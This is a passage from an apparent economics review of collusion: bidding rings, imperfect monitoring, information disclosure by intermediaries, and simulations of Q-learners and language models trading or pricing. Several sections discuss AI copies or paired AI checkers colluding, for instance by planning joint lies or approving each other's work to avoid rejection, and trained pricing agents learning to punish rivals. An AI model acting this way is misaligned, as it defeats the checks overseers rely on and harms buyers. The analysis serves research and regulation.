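One assumption is that the agents do not mind risk. If the two costs are 0.8 and 0.9, the bids are 0.767 and 0.8. The loser receives 0.667 from the buyer but has to pay 0.767 to the winner, who does the job at a cost of 0.8. Both lose money, although each expected a small profit when it agreed to the rules. A cautious supplier would want extra pay to take this risk, and one without cash might be unable to take part. The cross-checking scheme has the same weakness, since few suppliers would accept a possible fine of 255 on a part worth 20 or 30.

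The buyer must also know how likely each cost is. It sets the payment at 2/3 because costs are uniform between 0 and 1. If they were uniform between 0 and 1/2, the buyer would pay 1/3 on average in an ordinary auction without collusion, so a payment of 2/3 would be twice as much as necessary. The suppliers need the same knowledge to work out their bids.

Hagen (2023), in *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, drops this assumption and asks which rules prevent any group of suppliers from gaining by lying together, whatever their costs. If suppliers can exchange money and goods, the only such rule is a fixed price per unit, at which each supplies as much as it likes. If one supplier's report could change another's terms, the other would bribe it to lie. If two suppliers were offered different prices, the one offered the higher price would sell units that the other had made.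 But with a fixed price, the buyer cannot control the quantity and may get nothing.

Wu (2025), in *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, reaches a similar conclusion for a seller of one good who judges each mechanism by the lowest revenue it could bring in under collusion. The seller should post a price and run the knockout auction itself.

Later work has most closely examined the assumption that agents collude only after they have agreed to take part. In the example with costs of 0.8 and 0.9, suppliers who had compared their costs first would have refused the buyer's offer. Che and Kim acknowledge that such suppliers may stay away whenever both costs exceed 2/3, which happens one time in nine.

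Pavlov designed a selling mechanism that survives this earlier collusion. A buyer who stays out pays nothing. If only one buyer bids, it gets the good for 5/9. If both bid, the higher bidder gets the good and pays its bid to the other, who pays 5/9 to the seller. Buyers bid only if their value is at least 1/2, so the seller sells the good three times out of four and again earns 5/12 on average.

A ring of buyers would like to buy only when at least one of them values the good at more than 5/9. But it would have to share the gain equally among buyers of every value, because they would otherwise misstate their values to get it. A buyer with a value of 1 would then expect about 0.360 from the ring, compared with 0.375 from bidding separately, and would veto the plan.

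In *Optimal collusion-proof auctions*, Che and Kim (2009) find that the auction that would be best without collusion can be made collusion-proof in this stronger sense if at least one bidder is honest, the bidders belong to several rival rings, or the good has a real chance of going unsold. The procurement example meets none of these conditions. A buyer who cannot do without the job must offer a price that a supplier would accept even when both suppliers' costs are close to 1, and a ring could collect that price every time.

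Dequiedt reaches a less favorable result by changing what happens to an agent that refuses the side contract. In Pavlov's model, the refuser competes with the others as usual, which is why the buyer with a value of 1 could refuse without being worse off. In Dequiedt's, a third party can tell the remaining bidder to act in whatever way hurts the refuser most. With this threat, private information no longer hampers the ring, which acts like a single buyer. Dequiedt's model also differs in allowing only two possible values for the good, but Dequiedt considers the threat of punishment more important.

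The seller's loss from such a ring can be modest. In Pavlov's example, a seller facing a ring that acts as one buyer could post a price of about 0.58 and earn 0.385 on average, 8% less than the 0.417 it would earn without collusion.

### Copies of one model

Economists developed this theory for firms and taxpayers, so applying it to copies of one AI model requires inference. Copies can still have private information. For example, two suppliers that bid with the same model do not learn each other's costs by sharing it, because each supplier's costs are in its own records.

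An agent may predict very well how a copy of itself would bid at any given cost. The theory already allows for this, since in equilibrium each agent knows the other's strategy. Information rents arise anyway, because an agent with a low cost can pose as one with a high cost.

Copies of the same AI agent could collude more easily if they could prove their private information to each other, perhaps by sharing their records. They might also reason that either both will lie or neither will, and so choose to be honest. In either case, the ring would no longer have to reward its members for honesty, and private information would hinder collusion less than the theory assumes.

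In Laffont and Martimort's public project, when the two people nearly always have the same value, it can matter a great deal whether they can prove their values to each other. If they can, the government has to build the same small project whether one or both report a low value. If they cannot, it can cancel the project whenever the reports differ, which rarely happens, and do almost as well as if it knew their values. A pair with different values would like to hide the difference, but a side contract that let them do so would tempt a person with a high value to claim a low one in the far more common case where both values are high.

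Cross-checking copies that work from similar data is therefore risky. Their reports should agree, which makes the checks look easy, but if the copies can verify each other's information, they can also plan a joint lie without difficulty. They may not even need to communicate before deciding whether to take part, since each could work out from the same data when both should refuse.

Che and Kim's fixed payment is less vulnerable to suppliers learning each other's costs. Once the suppliers have committed, the buyer pays 2/3 even if they know those costs exactly. If they can compare costs before committing, a fixed price per unit is safer because it does not depend on what they hide from each other.

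## Theory: repeated dealings and who can see a cheat

The side contracts in the previous section hold because an imagined third party enforces them. In practice, colluders have to rely on repeated dealings for enforcement, which works only if they notice when one of them cheats. In 1964 the economist George Stigler suggested that secret price cuts are the greatest obstacle to collusion in markets that new firms cannot enter.

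### A partner who notices only some cuts

The two sellers in the earlier example each earn P = 10 from colluding, N = 6 from competing and D = 12 from undercutting the other. If each sees every price cut, they need a discount factor of at least 1/3 to sustain collusion. Keppo and colleagues extend this condition to sellers who sometimes miss a cut. The rival notices a cut with probability q, called its monitoring precision. If it notices, both sellers charge the low price forever. If it does not, collusion continues.

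A seller who cuts its price once earns D now. From the next period on it earns N with probability q and P with probability 1 − q, so the cut is worth

D + δ[qN + (1 − q)P]/(1 − δ).

Keeping to the high price is worth P/(1 − δ). That is at least as good as cheating if

δq(P − N) ≥ (1 − δ)(D − P),

which rearranges to

δ ≥ (D − P)/((D − P) + q(P − N)).

With the numbers above, the threshold is 0.33 if the rival notices every cut, 0.5 if it notices half of them, and 0.83 if it notices one in ten.

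In each seller's condition, q is the chance that its rival notices a price cut. Suppose seller A sees all of B's prices, while B notices only one in ten of A's cuts. To sustain collusion, B then needs a discount factor of at least 0.33 and A needs at least 0.83. The seller with better data is more tempted to cheat because its rival is unlikely to catch it. If both have a discount factor of 0.7, collusion fails because A's condition is not met. If A also noticed only one in ten of B's cuts, collusion would still require a discount factor of 0.83, because both sellers must meet their conditions and A already needs that much.

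Poor monitoring matters less for software that changes prices often. A seller that values income a year from now at 90% of income today has a daily discount factor of about 0.9997. With daily pricing, the condition holds even if the rival notices only one cut in 6,000. But this result assumes that a seller never mistakes an honest rival for a cheat and that punishment lasts forever. If false alarms were possible, one would eventually end the collusion for good.

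### When bad luck looks like cheating

Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied colluders who face false alarms. In their model, several firms sell the same product, and each decides how much to produce. Each firm knows its own output but not its rivals'. All of them see the market price, which depends on total output and demand, but none observes demand directly. A low price can therefore mean that a rival produced too much or that demand was weak.

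The firms agree on a trigger price and limit their output while the market price stays above it. If the price falls below it, they all switch to competitive output for a fixed number of periods, then return to the agreed limits. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes such a price war more likely. The limits hold if, for each firm, the expected loss from that added risk offsets the gain from producing a little more.

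In this equilibrium no firm cheats and every firm knows this, so only weak demand can start a price war. The firms still have to fight it. If they ignored low prices on the grounds that nobody had cheated, a firm could overproduce without risking a price war, and every firm would start to do so. During the war, each firm's competitive output is its best response to the others' output, so no firm gains by cutting back early.

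A simplified version with two output levels shows the trade-off. Let f be the probability of a low price when both sellers are honest, g the probability when one cheats, and T the length of the price war. The value of colluding, over and above what permanent competition would bring, is

v = (P − N)/(1 − δ + δf(1 − δᵀ)),

and cheating does not pay if

D − P ≤ δ(g − f)(1 − δᵀ)v.

Colluders who cannot see each other's output clearly do better with short price wars, provided the wars last long enough to deter cheating. This example uses the same profits as before, a discount factor of 0.9, and invented probabilities of f = 0.1 and g = 0.6. Cheating brings a gain of 2. If a price war lasts one period, the added risk of setting it off costs the cheat only 1.65 on average, too little to deter cheating. If it lasts two periods, the cost is 2.92 and the sellers stay honest. Their average profit is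 then 9.4 per period, compared with 10 if they could see each other's output and 6 under competition. A permanent price war would also deter cheating, but average profit would fall to 8.1 because bad luck would eventually set it off.

Two output levels are also enough in the full model. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) shows that some of the best equilibria in which all firms behave alike never use more than two.

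In Green and Porter's model, price wars are part of how a successful cartel works. Economists before them usually saw repeated price wars as a sign that a cartel kept failing, and some concluded that regulators did not need to intervene. Green and Porter's main example is American rail freight in the 1880s, where Porter's estimates suggest roughly one price war a year, each lasting about ten weeks.

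The firms need a signal that they all see, so that they start and end a price war together. If each saw only its own sales, one firm's punishment would look like cheating to the others. Green and Porter also think that a scheme this complex would most naturally come from an explicit agreement, although a tacit one is logically possible. The laboratory experiments in *Collusion with secret price cuts* support their doubt about tacit schemes. Players with imperfect information colluded less than players with perfect information, as the theory predicts, but they seemed to settle on the one-period Nash equilibrium instead of using trigger strategies. Poor information may therefore reduce collusion more than the theory implies.

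### Why colluders may prefer not to know demand

Green and Porter's firms would gain from knowing demand, because they could then tell low demand from cheating. But a colluder that knows demand also knows how much it could earn by cheating. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, study firms that know current demand when they set their prices and see each other's prices afterwards. Cheating is most profitable in a boom, because the cheat captures a larger market and is punished later, when demand will probably be closer to normal. The firms therefore have to lower their prices in a boom to remove the incentive to cheat.

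In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) derive the threshold for two sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. Booms and slumps are equally likely, and at a price of p, customers buy H − p units in a boom and L − p in a slump. The seller with the lower price gets the whole market, and the two sellers split it if their prices are equal.

The most profitable price is half the demand level, H/2 or L/2, which gives a joint profit of H²/4 or L²/4. In a boom each seller earns H²/8, and one that undercuts slightly takes nearly all of H²/4, so it gains H²/8. In return it gives up its share of all future profit, which averages (H² + L²)/16 per period. Cheating does not pay if

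H²/8 ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (H² + L²)/16,

which rearranges to

δ ≥ 2H²/(3H² + L²).

With H = 10 and L = 6, the threshold is 200/336, or about 0.60. If demand never changed, it would be 0.5.

With a discount factor of 0.55, sellers who know the level of demand cannot keep the price at 5 in a boom. The best they can do is charge 3 in a slump and 1.70 in a boom, for an average joint profit of 11.6. If neither knew the level of demand, the temptation to cheat would never rise above its average. They would charge 4 in every period and earn a joint profit of 16, which is 38% more.

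Not knowing demand helps sellers only when their discount factor is between 0.5 and about 0.59. Above 0.60, they earn 17 if they know demand and 16 if they do not. Below 0.5, they cannot collude in either case.

### An intermediary that blurs good news

Colluders can do better still if an intermediary knows the level of demand and chooses what to tell them. The intermediary could be a software company that collects data from competing firms and recommends prices to them. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, ask what it should reveal to maximize the sellers' joint profit. In their main model, the intermediary reveals the exact level of demand when demand is below a cutoff. When demand is above the cutoff, it reveals only that fact and recommends the price a monopolist would charge with the same information.

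Sellers benefit from knowing demand because they can adjust their price to it. But there is a limit to how much they can earn in one period before one of them prefers to take it all. With n sellers and an average joint profit of V, the limit is

δV/((1 − δ)(n − 1)).

If the intermediary reveals a boom that would push profit above this limit, the sellers have to cut their price. The intermediary does better to group the strongest periods with moderately good ones, so that the group's expected profit just reaches the limit. It leaves out the weakest periods because the sellers earn more by adjusting their price to those.

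Wang and Ye's example has only two levels of demand, so the intermediary makes them harder to tell apart by sometimes reporting a slump as a boom. At a discount factor of 0.55, its best policy is to misreport about one slump in three. Sellers who are told of a boom then know that it is real about three times in four, and charge 4.49. The table follows from Wang and Ye's formulas. Buyers' surplus is what the product is worth to buyers minus what they pay.

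| What the sellers learn | Price in a slump | Price in a boom | Joint profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact level of demand | 3.00 | 1.70 | 11.6 | 19.5 |
| Nothing | 4.00 | 4.00 | 16.0 | 10.0 |
| Every boom, and about two slumps in three | 3.00 or 4.49 | 4.49 | 16.5 | 9.3 |

Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, with identical products, prices are at least as high under selective disclosure as under full disclosure at every level of demand. In moderately good periods, the price exceeds what a fully informed monopolist would charge.

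The result depends on the market. If the sellers' products differ and demand is linear, the intermediary does best by revealing everything it knows. If the intermediary knows the sellers' common cost instead of demand, more accurate information can help buyers as well, because prices then follow costs more closely.

Sugaya and Wolitzky think their model fits RealPage fairly well. RealPage is an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. It does not show clients the detailed data behind its recommendations, but its stated reason appears to be antitrust risk. Sugaya and Wolitzky found no direct evidence that it withholds the data to keep clients from undercutting each other.

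Price records alone may not be enough to show which theory is right. Green and Porter expect a cartel's prices to fall after weak demand, while Rotemberg and Saloner expect them to fall in booms, yet both pairs cite the railroads of the 1880s as evidence. According to Sugaya and Wolitzky, later tests have mostly found that prices rise and fall with demand, as Green and Porter predict. But an intermediary that hides booms would produce much the same pattern, even if the sellers could see all of each other's prices.

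### Trading favors when costs are private

*Optimal Collusion with Private Information* (Athey and Bagwell, 2001) studies sellers who see each other's prices but know only their own costs, which change from one period to the next. Together they earn most if the seller with the lowest cost serves the market, so a seller with a high cost has to step aside. As in a bidding ring, it would rather claim that its cost is low. A bidding ring can pay its members to step aside, but these sellers instead promise whoever does so a larger expected share of the market in later periods.

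Suppose a buyer pays 10 for one unit each period and each seller's cost is either 2 or 6, with equal probability. If the sellers share the sales equally whatever their costs, their joint profit averages 6. If the lower-cost seller serves the buyer and they share sales only when their costs are equal, their joint profit averages 7.

The sellers need honest reports to earn the extra 1. A high-cost seller earns 1 on average if it admits its cost and 3 if it claims a low one, so it gains 2 by lying. A low-cost seller earns 6 if it is honest and 2 if it claims a high cost, so it loses 4 by lying. Suppose the seller that serves the buyer owes the other a favor worth F whenever their reports differ. Reporting a high cost instead of a low one then raises a seller's average payoff by F, because it may receive the favor and cannot owe it. Any favor worth between 2 and 4 therefore keeps both kinds of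 seller honest.

The sellers can repay favors without waste when their costs happen to be equal, because their joint profit is then the same whichever of them makes the sale. The repayment also affects what each gains by lying in that period, so a complete scheme must allow for that. Athey and Bagwell prove that if costs can take only certain levels, sufficiently patient sellers can earn as much as if they knew each other's costs.

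Sellers can trade favors only if they remember who owes what. Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico studied schemes that treat all sellers alike in every period, which rules favors out. They found that the best such scheme often has a rigid price that ignores costs, and no price wars. In the example, the sellers would earn 6 instead of 7. AI agents that lose their records between tasks would be in a similar position, because they could not later claim a favor.

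### Messages in place of observation

Colluders who cannot see each other's prices may be able to use sales figures to detect cheating. Industrial buyers often negotiate discounts in private, so a rival may learn how much a seller sold but not at what price. A secret discount mainly moves sales from one seller to another, so it shows up more clearly in each seller's share than in total sales. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) studied a scheme in which sellers that exceed their quotas compensate those that fall short. This removes most of the benefit of a secret discount without a price war that would hurt all the sellers.

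Their 2011 paper covers cartels in which sales are private too. Members report their own sales and pay each other based on the reports. Each has a reason to understate its sales to avoid paying, so low reports must also have a downside, such as a greater risk of a price war. Harrington and Skrzypacz found that this arrangement matches real cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins.

Awaya and Krishna (2016) showed that sales reports can help sustain collusion even when nobody can verify them. In their model, sellers can't see their rivals' prices or sales. When all of them charge the high price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, so each seller can use its own sales to predict what the others will report. A secret price cut weakens this correlation. The seller that cut its price can still invent a report, but it can no longer predict which report would match its rivals'.

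Suppose two honest sellers' reports disagree one time in ten, while a cheat's report disagrees with its rival's half the time. If a disagreement starts the two-period price war from the earlier example, a cheat gains 2 but has an expected loss of 2.3. Awaya and Krishna prove that, under certain conditions, sellers can collude almost perfectly if they exchange such reports, but not if they cannot communicate.

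Cartel members may not want to share all their information with each other. Sugaya and Wolitzky describe a European graphite cartel whose members passed a calculator around at meetings. Each member secretly added its own sales, so the group saw only the total. Each could then work out its own market share without learning anyone else's.

### What follows for agents with less or unequal data

Colluders generally benefit from data about each other's conduct. In *Mediated Collusion* (Ortner, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2024), a bidding ring with an intermediary earns more when the auction discloses more about the bids. Withholding such data should therefore make collusion harder, and withholding it from one agent may be enough. The restriction would have less effect on agents that interact often and value the future, or that can report their sales to each other. A regulator or company that cuts off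 the data would also have to watch for messages between agents that replace it.

For data about demand, the best policy depends on how patient the sellers are. At a discount factor of 0.55, shutting down the intermediary in the example would raise buyers' surplus only from 9.3 to 10, while making demand public would raise it to 19.5. At discount factors above 0.60, sellers who know demand no longer need price wars, and making demand public would leave buyers with 8.5, less than the 10 they get when sellers don't know demand. These predictions assume that sellers find the most profitable equilibrium, which learning programs may not do. Wang and Ye simulated Q-learners and found the opposite of the predicted ranking of full disclosure and no disclosure.

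The theory also suggests a different remedy for the two checkers, which is for the company to use a larger pool of checkers and hide who reviewed what. Suppose each of the two approves the other's work only to avoid having its own rejected in return. Hiding the logs would not protect a checker that broke this bargain with an honest rejection, because the other would notice at once that its work had been rejected. In a larger pool with hidden reviewers, an agent could retaliate only by rejecting everyone's work, including that of checkers that had always approved its own.

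## Simulations: traders who share private information

The theory so far shows when collusion can last, but not whether learning programs will arrive at it. Simulations can test that, and several model informed traders in a financial market, who earn more if they all trade less aggressively.

### The Kyle market

The standard model of trading on private information comes from the economist Albert Kyle, who published it in 1985. Each period has five steps:

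1. The informed traders learn the asset's value v, measured as the difference from its average.
2. Each informed trader submits an order, buying if v is positive and selling if it is negative.
3. Noise traders, who trade for unrelated reasons such as a need for cash, submit a random order u.
4. A market maker, the dealer on the other side of every trade, sees only the total of all orders, y. It sets the price p = λy.
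5. The asset pays v, so a trader who ordered x earns (v − p)x.

The market maker chooses λ, the price impact, so that the price is its best estimate of the value v. A large total may mean that informed traders are buying, or it may be noise. A larger order earns an informed trader a profit on more units, but it moves the price toward v and so reduces the profit on each unit.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, give exact results for two informed traders. Suppose v and u each have a standard deviation of 1, and each trader orders a fixed multiple β of the value, called its intensity. The first trader's average profit is

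β₁(1 − λ(β₁ + β₂)).

Its best choice is β₁ = (1 − λβ₂)/(2λ). If both traders choose this way, each trades 1/(3λ). The market maker's best estimate then requires λ = √2/3, or about 0.47, which makes each trader's intensity 0.71. A cartel that maximizes joint profit would trade 1/(2λ) in total, or 0.53 each. With λ held at 0.47, the outcomes are as follows:

| Conduct | Intensities | Average profits | Average price when v = 1 |
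|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 0.71 and 0.71 | 0.236 and 0.236 | 0.67 |
| Both keep to the cartel | 0.53 and 0.53 | 0.265 and 0.265 | 0.50 |
| The first cheats | 0.80 and 0.53 | 0.298 and 0.199 | 0.63 |

The cartel earns 9/8 of the competitive profit. If the traders could see each other's orders, the grim trigger would sustain the cartel at any discount factor above about 0.53. But they see only the price, and a trader who cheats adds only 0.27 to total orders when v = 1, while noise has a standard deviation of 1. Like Green and Porter's firms, they would often mistake noise for cheating.

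To keep these benchmarks exact, Tran and Yu hold λ fixed in most of their experiments, so a cartel would profit at the market maker's expense. If the market maker adjusted to the cartel, λ would rise to 0.5 and each trader would order 0.5 per unit of value. Each would then earn 0.25, only 6% more than in competition, and the noise traders would bear the cost.

### A market of learning traders

*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) replaces the informed traders with Q-learners. It also adds investors who ignore news about the asset and buy more when its price is below its long-run average. A pension fund that buys options as a hedge might behave this way.

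Their market maker tries to avoid both holding a large position and setting an inaccurate price. When there are many of these news-insensitive investors, the market maker mostly sets the price at which they will take the other side of the orders. When there are few, it focuses on estimating the asset's value, as in Kyle's model.

Each period brings a new asset, such as an option about to expire. In the main experiments, two Q-learners know its value, the previous asset's value and the previous price, and choose among 15 order sizes. They know nothing else about the market or each other. After each trade, a Q-learner revises its estimate for the order it chose:

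new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate for the next situation).

The learning rate α is 0.01 and the discount factor δ is 0.95. The traders choose at random at first and experiment less over time. The market maker also learns, by re-estimating its pricing rule from the last 10,000 periods. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and continued each run until neither trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. The runs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods.

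They measure success by how much of the gap between competitive and cartel profit the traders close:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(cartel profit − competitive profit).

With many news-insensitive investors, average Δ was between 0 and 1 at every noise level tested, so the traders earned more than they would have in competition. The reasons differed between low-noise and high-noise markets.

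### Punishment triggered by prices

When there was little noise and many investors who don't react to news, Δ averaged about 0.75. Profits were only about 10% above the competitive level, because even a full cartel would earn only an eighth more than competing traders.

To find out why the traders held back, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected order to the noise in one period, which moved the price as if someone had cheated. An extra order equal to 0.25% of a trader's usual order had no effect on average. Extra orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all made the traders more aggressive in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressive in the one after. This matches Green and Porter's theory, in which a price beyond a threshold triggers a punishment of fixed size. When Dou and colleagues stopped the traders from seeing the previous price, Δ fell to zero, which is good evidence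 that the traders' responses to prices sustained the high profits.

Dou and colleagues explain how the programs come to punish without having any concept of punishment. Early on, both programs order at random, and large orders appear most profitable. Both then place large orders, so prices move strongly with the asset's value and the profit from large orders falls to the competitive level.

Through occasional experiments, the traders then find that small orders earn more when the last price moved only moderately. Both learn to place small orders in that situation, which keeps price moves moderate, so the situation recurs. After a strong price move, large orders still look best, so both traders return to them for a while. This deters cheating, although neither trader adopted the behavior for that purpose.

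This mechanism works only if prices reveal what the other trader did. In the market with many news-insensitive investors, λ is about 1/500, so a cartel member orders about 125 units when v = 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 hides almost none of that order, but a standard deviation of 100 can easily hide cheating.

Dou and colleagues prove that when there are few such investors, price triggers cannot sustain collusion at any level of noise. Informed traders then have to limit their orders so that the market maker cannot infer too much. Tran and Yu's analysis of the pure Kyle market helps explain why reducing noise does not make collusion sustainable. If noise falls by half, the traders halve their orders to stay as well hidden, and the price reveals no more than before.

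### A shared bias against bold trades

When noise was high or there were few news-insensitive investors, the traders still earned more than they would have in competition. They did so because a bias in Q-learning led them to avoid large orders, not because of any threat of punishment.

An invented example shows how the bias arises. A bold order earns 4 or 20 with equal probability, for an average of 12, and a cautious order always earns 10. A trader starts with correct estimates and, after each order, averages its old estimate for that order with the latest result. If the bold order earns 20, its estimate rises to 16, and the trader keeps placing it until later results correct the estimate. If it earns 4, its estimate falls to 8. The trader then switches to the cautious order and, unless it experiments, never finds out that 8 is too low.

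This bias is greatest for large orders, because noise moves the profit on an order in proportion to its size. The traders can correct their estimates by experimenting, but less reliably in a noisy market, where a single result is weak evidence. Each trader would gain by increasing its own order, but because both make the same mistake, both earn more than they would if neither did. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through price triggers "artificial intelligence".

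Noise has opposite effects on the two mechanisms. When the noise had a standard deviation of up to about 3, nearly all the runs with high profits relied on price triggers, and Δ fell as noise rose. Above about 20, nearly all such runs relied on the learning bias, and Δ rose with noise. Hiding trading data to prevent punishment could therefore leave traders colluding through the bias instead. Fewer traders strengthen both mechanisms, while a higher discount factor strengthens only price triggers.

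Stronger collusion made prices less accurate and the market less liquid under both mechanisms. In the two-trader example with v = 1, the average price is 0.67 in competition and 0.50 under the cartel, so the average error rises from a third of the value to a half. In a 2023 draft, Dou and colleagues pointed out the paradox that traders need informative prices to police each other, but make prices less informative by colluding.

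Dou and colleagues call an outcome collusive if profits exceed the competitive level and each trader could gain in the short run at the others' expense. The outcome produced by the learning bias meets both conditions, although they acknowledge that it may not count as collusion under definitions that require punishment. In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects even to calling the price triggers collusion, because he sees no agreement between the traders.

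### Forcing one trader to cheat

To test for punishment, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including its agents, and force one agent in the copy to deviate for a single period. Both versions then continue with the same random draws, so any later difference comes from the deviation. They conclude that another agent is punishing the deviation if it responds more strongly than a rival maximizing only its current profit would, and if the deviation is unprofitable.

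The same test could work for the two checkers. The company could copy its system, make one checker reject a piece of work in the copy, and see whether the other then rejects more of the first checker's work.

In Tran and Yu's main trading market, Q-learners' orders were 86% of the way from the competitive level to the cartel level. But when one trader was forced to deviate, its rivals did not respond, and it gained about 23% of a competitive period's profit. Traders that valued only current-period profit, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, restricted their orders even more.

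Two further experiments suggest that the learning bias is the cause. When Tran and Yu showed the traders what every other possible order would have earned, the traders traded at about the competitive level. A single Q-learner that had no rival and placed no weight on future profits also traded too little. At Tran and Yu's learning rate of 0.15, its order fell about 0.35 short of the best order, which was 1 per unit of value. The shortfall shrank in proportion to the square root of the learning rate, so at Dou and colleagues' rate of 0.01 it would be about 0.09.

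The two papers agree about this market. It has no news-insensitive investors, so Dou and colleagues' theory predicts the learning bias without price triggers.

Tran and Yu also ran Dou and colleagues' low-noise market with their own Q-learners, but found much weaker collusion. When one trader deviated, rivals changed their orders by an average of only 0.41 per unit of value, whereas competitive traders in this market order about 167 per unit. The deviating trader still gained about 1% of a period's competitive profit. Dou and colleagues' numerical tests had suggested that no small change of strategy would be profitable.

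The learning rate may explain part of this difference, since a high rate makes a Q-learner forget sooner. Tran and Yu's traders also trained for millions of periods, while even the shortest of Dou and colleagues' runs took about 20 million. If learning rate and training length are the reason, price triggers emerge only from slow and very long training, and would be less likely in practice. Neither paper tests this explanation.

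### Language models as traders

Tran and Yu also gave language models the role of informed trader. In the prompt, they explained the market in plain words, listed the last 30 periods and told the model to maximize its total profit. They did not mention competition, collusion or punishment.

Of 140 deviation tests on traders that nobody had told to punish, some of them trained for the task, only two showed a statistically significant response, about as many as chance would produce. A model told to punish raised its intensity by 0.34 after a deviation if it could see the other trader's orders. If it saw only total orders, it reacted to noise so often that its response to a real deviation was indistinguishable from zero. The tests therefore cannot rule out weak punishment where traders see only total orders, although a response that weak would do little to deter deviation.

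Some untrained models followed trading rules that took little account of the market, which could look like collusion. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ordered 0.80 per unit of value when noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and 0.93 when it was 2. The competitive intensity rises from 0.35 to 1.41 over that range, so the model traded at more than twice the competitive level in the quiet market and below even the cartel level in the noisy one. A researcher who had run only the noisy market might have reported collusion. GPT-5.5, the newest model tested, traded at the competitive level in both markets.

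Reinforcement learning also produced habits like this. Tran and Yu trained an even smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, against copies of itself. With noise of 2, the model learned to order one unit for each unit of the asset's value. This happens to be close to the cartel level of 1.06, and the model earned 15% more than it would have under competition. But it placed the same order when it traded alone, and neither copy responded to a deviation.

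Letting traders talk made little difference. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange one message per period, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together. None contained a threat, and no trader responded to a deviation.

### How the training rival shapes a pricing agent

Tran and Yu's clearest evidence of learned punishment comes from a pricing game. Two firms make a similar product at a cost of 1, and customers gradually shift to the cheaper one. The competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist would charge about 1.93. Q-learners punish in this game, as Calvano and others had found in 2020. When one firm cuts its price, the other cuts by 1.3 times as much in the next period, and the first firm loses money by deviating. But Q-learners also cut their prices after a rival raises its own, so they respond to any departure from the usual pattern.

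Before training, Qwen3-0.6B charged far more than a monopolist would and did not respond to its rival. Tran and Yu trained it against three kinds of opponent, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first run for each kind of opponent. A response of 1 means the copy fully matched a 10% price cut, and the last column is in multiples of one period's competitive profit.

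| Opponent in training | Usual price with a copy | Profit relative to competition | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0 | −0.08 |
| A rival that copies the agent's last price | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0 | +0.39 |
| A rival that often undercuts | 2.00 | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

The agent trained against a copy of itself learned to set its price half a unit above its cost. The copy never systematically undercut it, so the agent had no reason to track the copy's price.

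The agent learned to keep its price high against the rival that copied its last price, because that rival matched any cut in the next period. But the rival never cut first, so the agent never learned to respond to a cut. Two agents trained this way each charge 2.00, and either could profit by undercutting the other.

The third rival charged the monopoly price but cut it by 10–25% about half the time. The agent learned to match these cuts. Matching was immediately profitable because the rival usually returned to its high price, so the agent matched for that profit and not to deter further cuts. When the agent faced a copy of itself, the same matching made undercutting unprofitable. A developer could therefore train an agent for ordinary competition and, by selling it to two competing firms, enable them to sustain a high price.

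The last two pairs have nearly the same prices and profits, so a regulator that judges by outcomes would treat them alike. But one pair's high prices would collapse as soon as either firm tried cutting its price, while the other pair's would be harder to undercut.

This enforcement is weak. It appeared in four of the nine runs against the undercutting rival, and with so few runs the true share could be from 14% to 79%. In two of the other runs, the copies drove each other's prices down to cost or below. The pairs that did punish price cuts usually deterred only large ones. In the first run, a 20% cut lost money, but cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

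### The price war that agents rarely tried

The agent's most profitable response to the undercutting rival was a price war. If the agent dropped its price well below both the competitive price and the rival's price, the rival stopped cheating for ten periods. A price war cost the agent 27% of one period's competitive profit, but starting one every time the rival cheated would have earned 5% more than the best alternative. No language model learned to do this without help. In each of the nine runs, the model responded to cheating about 40,000 times but started a price war at most 23 times, too rarely for training to reinforce it.

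Tran and Yu then replaced one answer in ten with a price war during training. The Qwen3-0.6B agents learned to use it in all four runs, but in three of them they used it only in situations like those they had practiced it in. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war without help in 49 of 50 runs, though they needed about 30 times as much experience.

Small models may therefore miss effective punishments mainly because they do not try them. Larger untrained models, with up to 32 billion parameters, did not try the price war more often than small ones. But someone could add examples of it to the training data, or a more capable model might find it without help.

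Most untrained models did not punish price cuts in the pricing game either. Of the nine that Tran and Yu tested, only GPT-5.2 did. When a rival cut its price by 10%, GPT-5.2 matched the full cut, whereas a firm maximizing only its current profit would have matched 37% of it. But GPT-5.2 reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

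The models' writing did not reliably predict their behavior. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Some of the other models mentioned them in up to 16% of responses but did not retaliate.

### From the simulations to real markets

In both papers, the informed traders all have the same information. The simulations therefore show what can happen when colluders know more than the rest of the market, but not what can happen when each colluder has different information. Two real funds would probably have different estimates of an asset's value, so each could mistake the other's honest trade for cheating.

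Training time is another obstacle. At one trade per second, the shortest of Dou and colleagues' runs would take about eight months and the longest about 1,600 years. Dou and colleagues reply that trading firms train their programs in simulated markets before using them. But a firm would not normally be able to train against its rivals' programs, and Tran and Yu's pricing results suggest that an agent's conduct depends heavily on its opponent in training.

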